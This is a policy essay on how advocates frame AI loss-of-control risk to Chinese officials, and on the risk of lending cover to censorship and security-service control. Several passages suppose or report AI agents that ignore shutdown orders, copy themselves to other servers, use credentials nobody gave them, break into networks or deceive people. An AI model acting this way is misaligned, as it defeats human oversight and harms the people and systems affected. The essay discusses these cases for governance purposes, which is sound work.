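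Officials have used the same wording. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Before the summit that month, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* counted the Brookings essays as progress towards a common understanding, while the official talks had still not resumed. It is hard to tell how much the essays contributed to Bessent's announcement, since the administration had its own reasons to worry about powerful new models.

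Two American specialists disagree about how much the threat of terrorism influences Beijing. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offered what he called a "half-baked take" that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists. He said they think of terrorists as domestic and from a particular ethnic group, and that their fear of outsiders is mostly fear of the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, thought Sheehan was wrong. He argued that the Party plans obsessively for the worst case, and has been calm about AI-assisted weapons mainly because it doubted that AI added much to what attackers could already do.

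If Gewirtz is right, a demonstration of what current models can do might change an official's mind. But if Sheehan is right, the official may agree politely about terrorists but still see America as the real danger. He may also direct the new safeguards at a group of Chinese citizens.

The Chinese essays already include a very broad view of who might misuse AI. Li Qiang, who heads a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, counts companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as non-state actors, alongside terrorists and loose groups of hackers. He thinks such actors can almost never be relied on to use advanced AI responsibly. The dangers he lists include attempts to split the country and to influence government decisions. His remedies include identity checks, labels on AI-generated content, government campaigns against misuse and reports from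 the public.

In another, more careful essay in the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao writes that counter-terrorism measures for AI should not systematically violate privacy or free expression, or discriminate against particular groups. But he also warns against letting privacy rules weaken the fight against terrorism. A visitor can avoid some of the ambiguity by saying "terrorists and criminal groups planning biological or cyber attacks" instead of "non-state actors". The same term caused a similar problem in the Chinese translation of the London scientists' statement.

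Even with a narrow definition, most safeguards against misuse apply to users. A laboratory could turn away every terrorist and still lose control of a model during training. Some measures would help with both risks. Li also recommends testing systems throughout their lives, reporting incidents and restricting the release of high-risk models. Sun wants cloud companies to check the background of customers who train large models, which would help a government find out who is building them. But concern about misuse gives officials little reason to ask for shutdown tests, since a model that obeys a terrorist would pass them.

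### Accidents and the economy

The Party-survival wording makes it harder to get a government to tell another government about a failure, because a party that fears for its survival has good reason to hide its accidents. The cross-border wording supports such disclosure, since reporting some accidents can help a government avoid the misunderstanding it fears.

Xiao gives the example of a false warning or an unintended cyber operation that the other side mistakes for a deliberate attack. She suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies of each government. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun hopes that discussing shared dangers could help the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He lists loss of control among their shared technical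 problems, along with models that nobody can fully interpret and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as facts. Grouping it with these problems makes it safe for a cautious official to raise, but also makes it sound like another software fault.

An official may also conclude that the danger is foreign AI and that the solution is to keep it out. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's model Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. More such bans might protect Chinese networks, but they would place no requirements on Chinese laboratories.

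A warning to another government can also reveal too much. Guest and Williams point out that a country that admits the AI in its critical infrastructure is unreliable tells its rivals where to attack. The two sides would therefore have to agree on what a warning contains. It could describe what the system did, whether it is still running and which foreign networks it may have reached, but leave out how to reproduce the failure.

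The economic wording is the least politically awkward. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Beijing handles new technology in three stages, which he calls "control, harness, govern". The government first controls online speech, then spreads the technology through the economy, and later deals with its side effects. For AI, he dates the first stage to 2021–2023. The government now promotes "AI+", the use of AI in fields such as manufacturing and health care, and is beginning to regulate some of the social effects.

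An official responsible for AI+ wants factories and hospitals to trust the AI they buy. An agent that ignores its operator or deletes production data would harm his programme this year, which gives him a reason to support testing now. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) includes reliability failures in its short agenda for talks between the two governments but excludes export controls.

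However, the economic argument justifies tests only while the failures cost more than the tests do. It also gives little reason to test a powerful model that a laboratory has not yet released, because that model has no customers yet. And since a system can replace a million workers while working perfectly and staying under control, an official who is mainly worried about jobs may respond with retraining schemes that leave the technology as it is.

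### One talking point in two versions

The visitor now has a few minutes with an official at the industry ministry. The Party-survival version of her request might read:

> If developers could not stop a highly capable AI system, the Party would lose power along with every other government. To protect its rule, the Party should require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities and to prove that they can shut such systems down.

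The human-control version might read:

> President Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control. Developers of highly capable systems should show that they meet this standard by proving that they can shut those systems down. They should report serious incidents to the authorities, and American developers should do the same.

The requests are identical, except that the second one also applies to American companies.

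The phrase "protect its rule" in the first version could send the proposal to officials who handle political security. They might define a serious incident as a chatbot insulting a leader or helping people organise a protest. Companies would then spend their time recording forbidden answers. An engineer who noticed an agent using a password that nobody had given it might not report it, because the agent had not said anything political.

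The shutdown test could go wrong in the same way. Officials worried about public opinion might ask companies to show that they can take a chatbot offline within minutes. A company could pass that test and still be unable to stop an agent that had copied itself to other computers. The visitor might later read that China had introduced shutdown tests and incident reports, and think she had succeeded.

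The second version could fail in ways that are harder to notice. A company might take "human control" to mean that a person clicks "approve" before each action, and that person might soon stop reading what they approve. An official might take "control" to mean control by the Party, or think of 可控 ("controllable") in the sense of technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

Or he might say that China already has incident reporting. Li Qiang lists several Chinese laws and regulations that require it, and the CAC issued more detailed rules for cybersecurity incidents in 2025. But a company could assume that only intruders cause cybersecurity incidents, and overlook its own model breaking the rules during a test. The reference to American developers makes the request fairer, but it also lets the official wait for Washington to go first.

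These misreadings would mostly waste time, whereas the first version could leave China with more censorship and no better control of AI. They are also easier to correct, because the visitor can ask whether a system stopped when told to, and an engineer can check. The visitor would find it much harder to argue with Chinese officials about what threatens the Party.

She could prevent many of the mistakes by defining her terms:

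In a shutdown test, an independent tester orders a system to stop during a long task and checks that every copy stops and stays stopped. An incident occurs when a system keeps working after such an order, uses access nobody gave it, or hides what it has done.

This definition covers only what a system does. Adding that political statements do not count as incidents would make it clearer, but a Chinese participant might not dare to repeat that exemption, so the visitor can exclude speech without saying so. In Chinese, she could also use 无法关停 ("cannot be shut down"), which is harder than 可控 to confuse with Party control or Chinese-made chips.

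She could make the Party-survival version safer by attaching the same definitions to it. But an official may pass on only the opening sentence, and that sentence may determine whether engineers or political-security officials receive the proposal.

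## The danger of giving cover to political repression

A foreigner's warning that AI threatens the Chinese Communist Party could help repression in three ways. Officials could take "controllable AI" to mean politically obedient AI. Chinese companies could use AI safety techniques to censor their models. The government could quote foreign experts as if they had approved its existing controls.

Chinese officials and companies already do the first two, though there is no sign that foreign warnings started either. There is less evidence on quotation, and most of it comes from older disputes over terrorism and the internet.

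### When "controllable" means obedient

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was worried AI could threaten Communist Party rule. The passage quoted in Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) is about chatbots whose answers might "spur people to question party rule", so the report supports the regime-security argument less than it first appears to. The remedies the newspaper described also targeted speech. Companies had to filter political material out of their training data, and chatbots had to pass an ideological test before release. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities also took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful over three months.

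A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out the detailed requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only a recommendation, but it is meant to support the registration of AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, a company must check a sample of the content. If more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not use that source. It must filter everything it collects, using keywords, human checks or classifiers (models that sort content into categories). The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week.

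The test uses three sets of questions:

- At least 2,000 questions check for 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of them.
- At least 500 are questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% or more of those sampled.
- At least 500 are questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

The chatbot should answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. To pass, a company therefore has to produce answers that the authorities will accept, rather than make its chatbot silent about politics.

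The first of the 31 risks is inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Others include discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. Loss of control is not on the list. Some of the standard's other requirements could help slightly against loss of control, such as checking models for backdoors and keeping the training environment separate from the public service. But a model could pass all three sets of questions and still ignore an order to shut down. Like the 2023 rules, the standard covers only services offered to the public.

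The ambiguity of *anquan* affects the title as well. The standard's own English title refers to "security requirements", but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety" for its translation because it judged the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. The choice is defensible, but it puts a ban on subversive content under the heading of AI safety. TC260, the committee behind the standard, also produced the 2024 framework that warned of AI seeking power. A foreign scientist who praises "TC260's work on AI safety" may mean only the framework, but the praise also covers the censorship rules.

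Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested how this kind of obedience looks to a user. They wrote requests from an imaginary citizen who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about the foreign democracy. One of them, Kimi, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

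The models also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the requests supported the government (54% compared with 24%). This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together.

The gap between China and the foreign country was much smaller when Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese, but the models then often gave evasive answers instead of refusing. American models also refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign country. The researchers could not separate the effect of regulation from that of training data or general caution, and they found no statistically significant overall difference between Chinese and American models in how specifically political their refusals were. The results are good evidence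 that Chinese models treat Chinese politics as a special case, but weaker evidence of why they do.

Counting refusals also misses much of the control. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* tested three versions of DeepSeek's model on the same questions in Chinese. The share of complete answers fell from 52% to 30% and then to 2%, and most of the latest version's answers were evasive. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that refusals in one family of models fell to zero over three generations while the models increasingly steered their answers. A company that may refuse no more than 5% of permitted questions about China has an obvious reason to steer answers instead, though neither source shows that the rule was the cause.

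If a visitor tells a Chinese official that the Party needs controllable AI, the official can truthfully reply that China already tests chatbots before release and has published the pass marks. The visitor would have given him a chance to present censorship as an answer to loss of control.

### Why rulers may see AI as protection

Officials also know from experience that AI can help keep the Party in power. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman measured this effect in *AI-tocracy* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023).

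Researchers took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They matched these to a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

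A tense or wealthy city might have more protests and also buy more technology, without one causing the other. The economists addressed this by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. Unrest they could attribute to the weather was also followed by more purchases.

They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest, and the results suggest that it did. Weather that normally encourages protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This evidence is indirect, because the economists could not observe cameras preventing protests. GDELT also counts only events that reach the news, so part of the drop could reflect less reporting.

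The companies also produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, including products for commercial customers, and they became more likely to export. The Chinese AI industry therefore includes companies that have grown by selling tools for political control, and they would gladly sell more to a government that felt threatened.

For many officials, AI has been a way to stop people from threatening the Party. A camera that recognises faces cannot make plans or copy itself to a server abroad, so *AI-tocracy* doesn't show how rulers would react to a superintelligence. But a visitor who makes officials fear for the Party's survival cannot choose how they respond. They may turn to more surveillance, because they already know it works and nobody can yet show them a reliable way to control a superintelligence.

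### Using safety techniques to censor

In September 2025, Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University had built a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that was "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project.

The collaboration is real, and one of its aims was to avoid political topics. But Huawei's success rate covered a group of "common harmful issues", which included toxic speech and incitement to crime as well as politics. The group contained 14 threats, according to *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025), and there is no separate figure for politics. The rate dropped to about 40% when users disguised their requests, for example through role play or code, and Huawei gave an overall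 score of 83%. All of these numbers come from the company itself.

Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* describes ordinary safety training. The developers started with Chinese and foreign laws and "core values" (核心价值观), and from these wrote training examples in Chinese and English, each with a safe reply and the reasoning that leads to it. They trained the model on the examples, adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and tested its safety and general ability. An American company could use the same steps to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb. Huawei said the model lost less than 1% of its performance, and the partners released it for anyone to download.

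(Anyone checking these claims should know that *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), published six months earlier, describes a different model that is also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe.)

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, that nearly all the main methods for aligning models can be used for censorship, because they work equally well no matter who decides what counts as harmful. A developer can filter facts out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or add a classifier that blocks an answer at the last moment. *Financial Times* journalists saw the last of these in the Chinese model Yi-large, which wrote an answer critical of Xi and then replaced it with a refusal. The CAC has reportedly required companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must decline,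 about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

Ball and Hackemann also cite an example from outside China, Elon Musk's changes to his own chatbot, Grok, after it gave answers he disagreed with. It can be hard to tell from a refusal whether the developer wanted to protect users or to censor. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a set of requests and checking whether the model refuses less often, which would suggest censorship. None of this is a reason to give up safety research, as Ball and Hackemann explicitly say, because models without safeguards can help criminals and autonomous systems will need more reliable control. They also acknowledge that governments have cruder tools, such as banning a foreign model.

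The danger varies a lot between techniques. The ratings below are judgements.

| Technique | Use against loss of control | Use for censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown tests | High | Low, if they test whether every copy stops |
| Isolated networks and limited permissions | High | Low |
| Incident reports | High | High, if officials count political answers as incidents |
| Training a model to refuse requests | Limited, since a model can misbehave without a bad request | High |
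| Classifiers that read requests and answers | Moderate, since they can flag an agent's suspicious actions | High |
| Research on a model's internal workings | Potentially high | Mixed, since it can also undo censorship |

Frank gives an example of the last of these. In most of the models he studied, removing an internal pattern associated with political sensitivity ended the censorship and produced accurate answers, but one model invented false historical events instead.

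The regime-security argument is mostly a case for the techniques in the first three rows. Sharing a method for shutdown tests gives a censor very little help, but helping a Chinese laboratory build better classifiers may directly improve its censorship, even if both sides talk only about rogue agents.

### Quoting foreigners as approval

There seems to be no documented case of Beijing citing a foreigner's warning about runaway AI to justify censorship. The closest example shows how easily specific praise can become general. When Geoffrey Hinton credited many Chinese officials with understanding the existential risk, one news report ran under a headline that he "praises China's AI governance". That governance includes the content rules, which he did not discuss in the reported remarks.

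Counter-terrorism offers a much more serious precedent. After the attacks of September 2001, Beijing began to present its conflict with Uighur separatists in Xinjiang as part of the global war on terrorism. In January 2002 the government published a paper that blamed "East Turkistan" forces for more than 200 incidents and 162 deaths since 1990. That August the United States designated one small group, the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, as a terrorist organisation, and the UN listed it in September. The American government then attributed all the incidents to that group, which the Chinese paper had not done.

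Washington tried to limit the damage. In Shanghai in October 2001, President George W. Bush said publicly that the war on terrorism must never be an excuse to persecute minorities. But officials used the listing for far longer than they repeated his warning. China built a system of mass surveillance and detention in Xinjiang in the name of fighting terrorism and extremism, and a government white paper in 2019 presented its policy as part of the worldwide struggle against both. In 2020 the United States removed the group from one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that it still existed. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's counter-terrorism policies in Xinjiang had led to serious human rights violations, possibly including crimes against humanity.

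Foreign rhetoric was only part of the cause. China had run "strike hard" campaigns in Xinjiang in the 1990s, and it signed a regional treaty against "terrorism, separatism and extremism" three months before the September 11 attacks. China also faced real attacks, including one at Kunming railway station in 2014 that killed 31 people. The mass detentions began about fifteen years after the American listing. The United States added legitimacy, which made it harder for Washington to object later to the label, though it could still object to what China did under it.

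At the UN, democracies were more careful about wording. Russia introduced a resolution on information security in 1998, and in 2011 it joined China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in proposing a code of conduct. Western governments generally used "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data from attack. Under the code, states would also cooperate in curbing information that undermined other countries' political and social stability, so a critical article could count as a security threat just as a computer virus would.

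The sponsors submitted a revised code in 2015, but the General Assembly never adopted either version. Western diplomats had kept discussing attacks on networks without agreeing that foreign news counted as one.

A later Russian initiative went further and led to a convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Careful drafting helped a great deal. Negotiators kept out most offences based on political content and added a clause against using the convention to suppress human rights. But governments can also use it to share electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and critics fear that this will include the crimes that some states charge dissidents with.

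A scientist's remark at a conference carries much less weight than a terrorist listing or a treaty, so the harm from one quotation is probably small. The harm would be greater if foreign governments put "AI that threatens political stability" into a joint statement, because officials could cite it for decades. The regime-security argument makes such a phrase a natural choice, since it appeals to a government's interest in political stability.

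### Whether the speaker shares the blame

People who use the argument can reasonably reply that China was censoring the internet long before anyone warned it about superintelligence. Internet rules issued in 2000 already banned content that subverted state power. Singer and Sheehan describe how the CAC made content control the priority in its AI rules, beginning with recommendation algorithms in March 2022, when it told companies to promote "positive energy". Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, four months before Musk's visit. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* shows that a draft from October 2023 already contained both the 5% limit on training sources and a list of 31 risks, two years before the national standard took effect. Huawei and Zhejiang University also didn't need a foreign visitor to learn safety training.

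One more foreign warning may therefore change very little. But Chinese officials disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Semafor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some are reluctant to regulate it too much in case China falls behind. Chinese scholars and companies persuaded the CAC to soften its generative AI rules in 2023, so advice from outside government can matter when officials are undecided. A famous foreigner who says AI could end Party rule gives advocates of tighter control something to quote against their colleagues.

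Staying silent can do harm too. A regulator can spend years improving a list of 31 risks without noticing that loss of control is missing from it. If a Chinese laboratory then lost control of a powerful system, the victims would include people the censorship already harms.

This is a strong reason to talk to Chinese officials about loss of control, but a weaker reason to tell them that the Party's rule is at stake. A visitor can describe the same danger as a loss of human control, and there is no evidence that this wording persuades fewer officials.

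A person who warns an authoritarian government about AI may become complicit in its repression, depending mostly on what she contributes and what she could have foreseen. If she describes a technical danger and a ministry later uses her words to defend a rule she never discussed, she bears little of the blame. She bears more if she calls political control a safety measure, or keeps quiet after learning that officials have quoted her in support of that claim. If she helps build a filter after being told it will block political questions, she is participating in repression, whatever her reasons.

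The people harmed by the visitor's mistake would have no say in it. A citizen who asks a chatbot how to organise a petition did not agree to get a worse answer so that the visitor could get a minister's attention. She may believe he would accept this because it makes a catastrophe less likely, but she can't ask him, and the repression is much more certain than the benefit. She should also be cautious because she is free to leave the country.

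### Safeguards for the speaker

The most useful precaution is still to name the technical failure every time. Praise should likewise go to a particular measure, such as independent testing of agents, rather than to "China's approach to AI safety".

The visitor can also defend free speech in a statement of her own, which no Chinese participant has to repeat. She could publish something like this in English and Chinese on the day of the meeting:

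> My subject was AI systems that keep running after people order them to stop. I do not support limits on the political questions people may ask these systems or the answers they may receive.

Journalists can check a quotation against the statement, but publishing it may mean she isn't invited again. If she isn't willing to publish it, she should at least refuse to sign a joint text that mentions "political stability", "harmful information" or "core values", and she should have someone she trusts read the Chinese version.

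In joint research, she can insist on separate scores for toxic speech and politics, which Huawei's 83% combines in a single number. A test should report refusals to help with a bomb separately from refusals to help with a petition, and it should count evasive answers in Chinese as well as outright refusals. If the Chinese partners can't publish a political score, the project can leave out chatbot content and test only whether agents stop when told to, stay within their permissions and report what they did.

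Avoiding compromised partners is much harder. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include a police ministry research institute, but also DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, and Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities. If a visitor refused to meet anyone whose institution had helped write the content rules, she would be unable to talk to many of the people best able to understand loss of control. She can still ask what a particular team does and who will receive its results, though the team may not be free to tell her.

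Even with these precautions, she can't control how she is quoted. An editor can cut her statement, and Bush's warning shows how little a caveat may achieve even when an American president delivers it in China. She can correct a false report if she sees it, but she will probably never see an internal memo that cites her in support of a new filter. Nor can anyone take back a published technique. If a laboratory learns to monitor an AI agent for unauthorised actions, its engineers can later add political organising to the actions that trigger an alarm.

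## The danger of moving AI safety into the security services

A report that an AI agent has acted without authorisation could go to the laboratory's engineers, a technology regulator or the Ministry of State Security (MSS). If officials have been warned that AI threatens the Party, the MSS is an obvious choice, since protecting the Party is much of its job. The MSS might then classify the report, look for a foreign culprit and tell the engineers to keep quiet. It might also get the system switched off the same day, which a standards committee cannot do.

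### How a problem becomes a security problem

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how this kind of shift happens, calling it **securitization**. Someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, and if the right audience agrees, a government can take measures that its ordinary rules would not allow. A government can securitize a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

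Four things need identifying: who speaks, what they say is in danger, who has to accept the claim, and what exceptional measures follow.

A foreign visitor is the first to make the regime-security argument, but she is unlikely to succeed on her own. Buzan and colleagues think a speaker needs the standing to make claims about security, and a foreigner has very little standing on the survival of the Chinese Communist Party. She can only give the idea to someone with more standing, such as a minister, who can change it once the claim is his.

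She says that the Party's rule is in danger. She could have said that humanity is in danger, which is also a claim about survival and could justify emergency measures. Buzan and colleagues observed that appeals to protect a state or nation usually work better than appeals to protect humanity, partly because rivalry with other groups strengthens people's sense of belonging to their own. This helps explain why a threat to the Party might move an official more than a threat to everyone, and also why invoking it is riskier. A government that wants to protect its own rule has a reason to hide what it knows from foreigners, whereas wanting to protect humanity would give it a reason to share.

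In China, the audience for this argument is mainly the top leadership, including the members of the Central National Security Commission, whereas in a democracy it would include legislators and voters. Chinese companies and ministries have to obey the leadership's decision even if they disagree with it. Persuading a few leaders could therefore change policy quickly, with little of the open debate that might catch a mistake.

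Security measures could include classifying test results, stopping engineers from travelling, putting security officers in laboratories and starting a secret programme to build stronger Chinese AI. In Buzan and colleagues' account, a claim that something is a security threat succeeds once its audience would accept steps like these, even if nobody has taken them. The CAC followed ordinary procedure for its 2023 generative AI rules by publishing a draft and inviting comments, which a security ministry dealing with a threat to the Party would be unlikely to do.

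The theory doesn't fit China perfectly. It assumes that emergency measures interrupt normal politics, but the Chinese state has used sweeping security powers for decades without declaring an emergency. AI is also already part of China's national security doctrine, so the argument would not start the process, but it could move loss of control over AI into the narrower category of political security.

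### Whether the security services are taking over

There is little sign so far that China's security services are taking over AI safety. The official frameworks that describe AI escaping human control appeared under the guidance of the CAC, according to The Straits Times, and the tests that Hu Naying described came from an institute under the industry ministry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wants stronger security reviews and a platform to supervise AI, according to China Daily. It would be a much clearer sign of a takeover if his own ministry ran that platform.

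The CAC is hardly a neutral technical body either. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of who governs advanced AI in the two countries, notes that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Keeping loss of control out of the security services may therefore leave it with the officials responsible for censorship.

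### Secrecy

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the revision took effect that July. The law already covered state secrets and intelligence, and it now covers other documents, data, materials and items that concern "national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. It also allows the state security authorities to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if they think that person could harm national security while abroad.

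A revised state secrets law followed in May 2024. It requires government bodies and other institutions to protect "work secrets" as well, which are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked.

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou discovers that a model copied itself to a rented server during a test. A foreign scientist asks for the log to check whether her own laboratory's model does the same. The company's lawyer would probably refuse, even if no official had classified anything, because the log reveals a weakness in a leading Chinese system. He can't tell whether the law covers the log, and nobody will punish him for refusing.

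Foreign warnings about AI did not produce either law. Legislators were already discussing the counter-espionage revision in 2022 and passed it a month before Musk arrived in Beijing. The state secrets law applies to the whole government, and both laws are part of a much longer tightening under Xi. They are evidence of the powers officials could use if they began to treat AI accidents as a threat to the Party.

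China's rules on software flaws are a closer precedent for AI incident reports. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, that the companies' reports also reach the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which can use unrepaired flaws for hacking. AI incident reports could also end up with the MSS, because a reader could use a description of how an agent broke through a barrier to do the same.

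Hu's article on the Chinese tests appeared in a national newspaper while both laws were in force, which is evidence against a general clampdown. But Hu did not say which models had failed. Another laboratory would need that information to protect itself, and it is what a company or a security service would most want to keep secret.

Washington has also made its testing of AI models more secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up tests of the most advanced models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The same month, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main group of model testers, to pause publication of its evaluations while the order took effect. The Asia Society, which describes both steps, adds that close ties between the government and American laboratories can lead Beijing to see the laboratories as part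 of the national-security state. A Chinese official who wants to keep test results secret can point to the American example.

### Blaming foreigners

Counter-intelligence officers look for the person behind an event. That makes sense when the event is a theft, but an AI that escapes control may have nobody behind it.

Suspicion of foreigners already shapes how Chinese state media discuss AI safety. After the heads of three American companies called for slower development in September 2026, a China Daily editorial called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, Channel NewsAsia reported. The editorial was about a policy proposal that would have kept China behind, so it is weak evidence of how officials would explain an accident.

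Some of the suspicion is also reasonable, because Chinese officials have grounds to worry about American systems reaching Chinese networks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Moving AI safety into the security services would do harm when a failure originates in China. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory began attacking hospital computers, the MSS would look for whoever had hacked it. Sometimes a hacker would be responsible, but the cause might be that the developer had rewarded the model for finishing tasks and ignored how it did so. That finding would embarrass a leading Chinese company and leave the ministry with nobody to arrest. While investigators searched for a hacker, the company might leave the same model running for other customers.

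There seems to be no public case of Chinese investigators blaming foreigners for a home-grown AI failure. Hu's article suggests that technical staff can still discuss such failures without inventing an enemy.

### Travel limits and what scientists can say

Beijing has restricted travel by some AI specialists in several steps. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States, over concerns about data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad.

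China had long placed such travel limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and the heads of state companies, but applying them to people at private firms was unusual. According to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, the authorities chose people for their importance to the country as well as for their rank or employer.

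In September Bloomberg reported that some of these people's spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that summarised the story, stresses that the measures do not ban all such travel and that it is unclear whether they apply to every family.

New national rules on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments can stop a citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on exporting technology and may endanger the security of Chinese industry or technology. Officials normally have to give him their reasons in writing and tell him how to appeal, but they need not do either if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, according to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*.

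All these measures have causes other than fear of uncontrolled AI. Bloomberg's sources said a key aim was to prevent technology leaks. The Chinese government was also angry that Meta had bought Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. The government reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during its investigation. Officials said the September rules were also a response to Chinese people going abroad to run gambling and fraud operations.

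Chinese scientists have continued to warn about AI. According to MIRI, Andrew Yao said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. In January 2026 the People's Daily published a conversation with Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. That September he wrote in a paper shared with CBS News that the danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". The Party journal *Qiushi* warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026).

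The claim that security measures have silenced China's AI scientists is wrong, or at least much too broad. Most of the people who speak freely are senior academics talking about future systems in general. The travel limits fall on people inside companies, who would know if a particular Chinese model had hidden its abilities. A foreigner could therefore hear Yao discuss AI deception every year without learning of such a case.

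Silence is also hard to measure from outside. An engineer who decides against giving a talk leaves no record of the decision. If a company sends nobody to a workshop in London, the organiser will not know whether the authorities refused permission, its engineers were afraid to apply, or they were busy.

Police can treat an early warning of an emergency as a threat to public order, as they did in Wuhan. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates about a new illness resembling SARS. Four days later, police reprimanded him for making false statements. After he died of Covid-19, a central government inquiry criticised the reprimand and the police withdrew it. An engineer who reports a runaway AI agent could face a similar reprimand, especially if the government already believes that such agents threaten the Party.

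### Why talks may need the security services

Leaving the security services out is also dangerous. Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company starts breaking into hospital computers in another country overnight. The company's engineers know most about what it is doing, but they may have lost access to it. A standards committee has experts who could advise them, but it can't order a data centre to switch off its machines. The foreign ministry can call the other government if somebody tells it what has happened. The police and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) can find the machines, compel companies to act and work through the night.

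The Asia Society finds that neither China nor the United States has a single institution that combines technical testing, national-security authority, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomacy and access to the top leaders. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, CAISI can test a model but cannot stop its release, while agencies with more power know less about testing. In Beijing, several research institutes can test models but lack the authority to set security priorities. They also do not appear to have the police links needed to run tests under classified conditions.

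The Asia Society traces the end of the Geneva talks to the same gap. Diplomats and White House staff with general responsibilities ran the channel, and it did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society accepts that distrust also mattered, but says that even two leaders who wanted to cooperate would have had nobody to carry out the details. None of the six Chinese bodies that the White House listed for Geneva was a security ministry or part of the army, so the people who could have enforced an agreement may not have heard the discussion.

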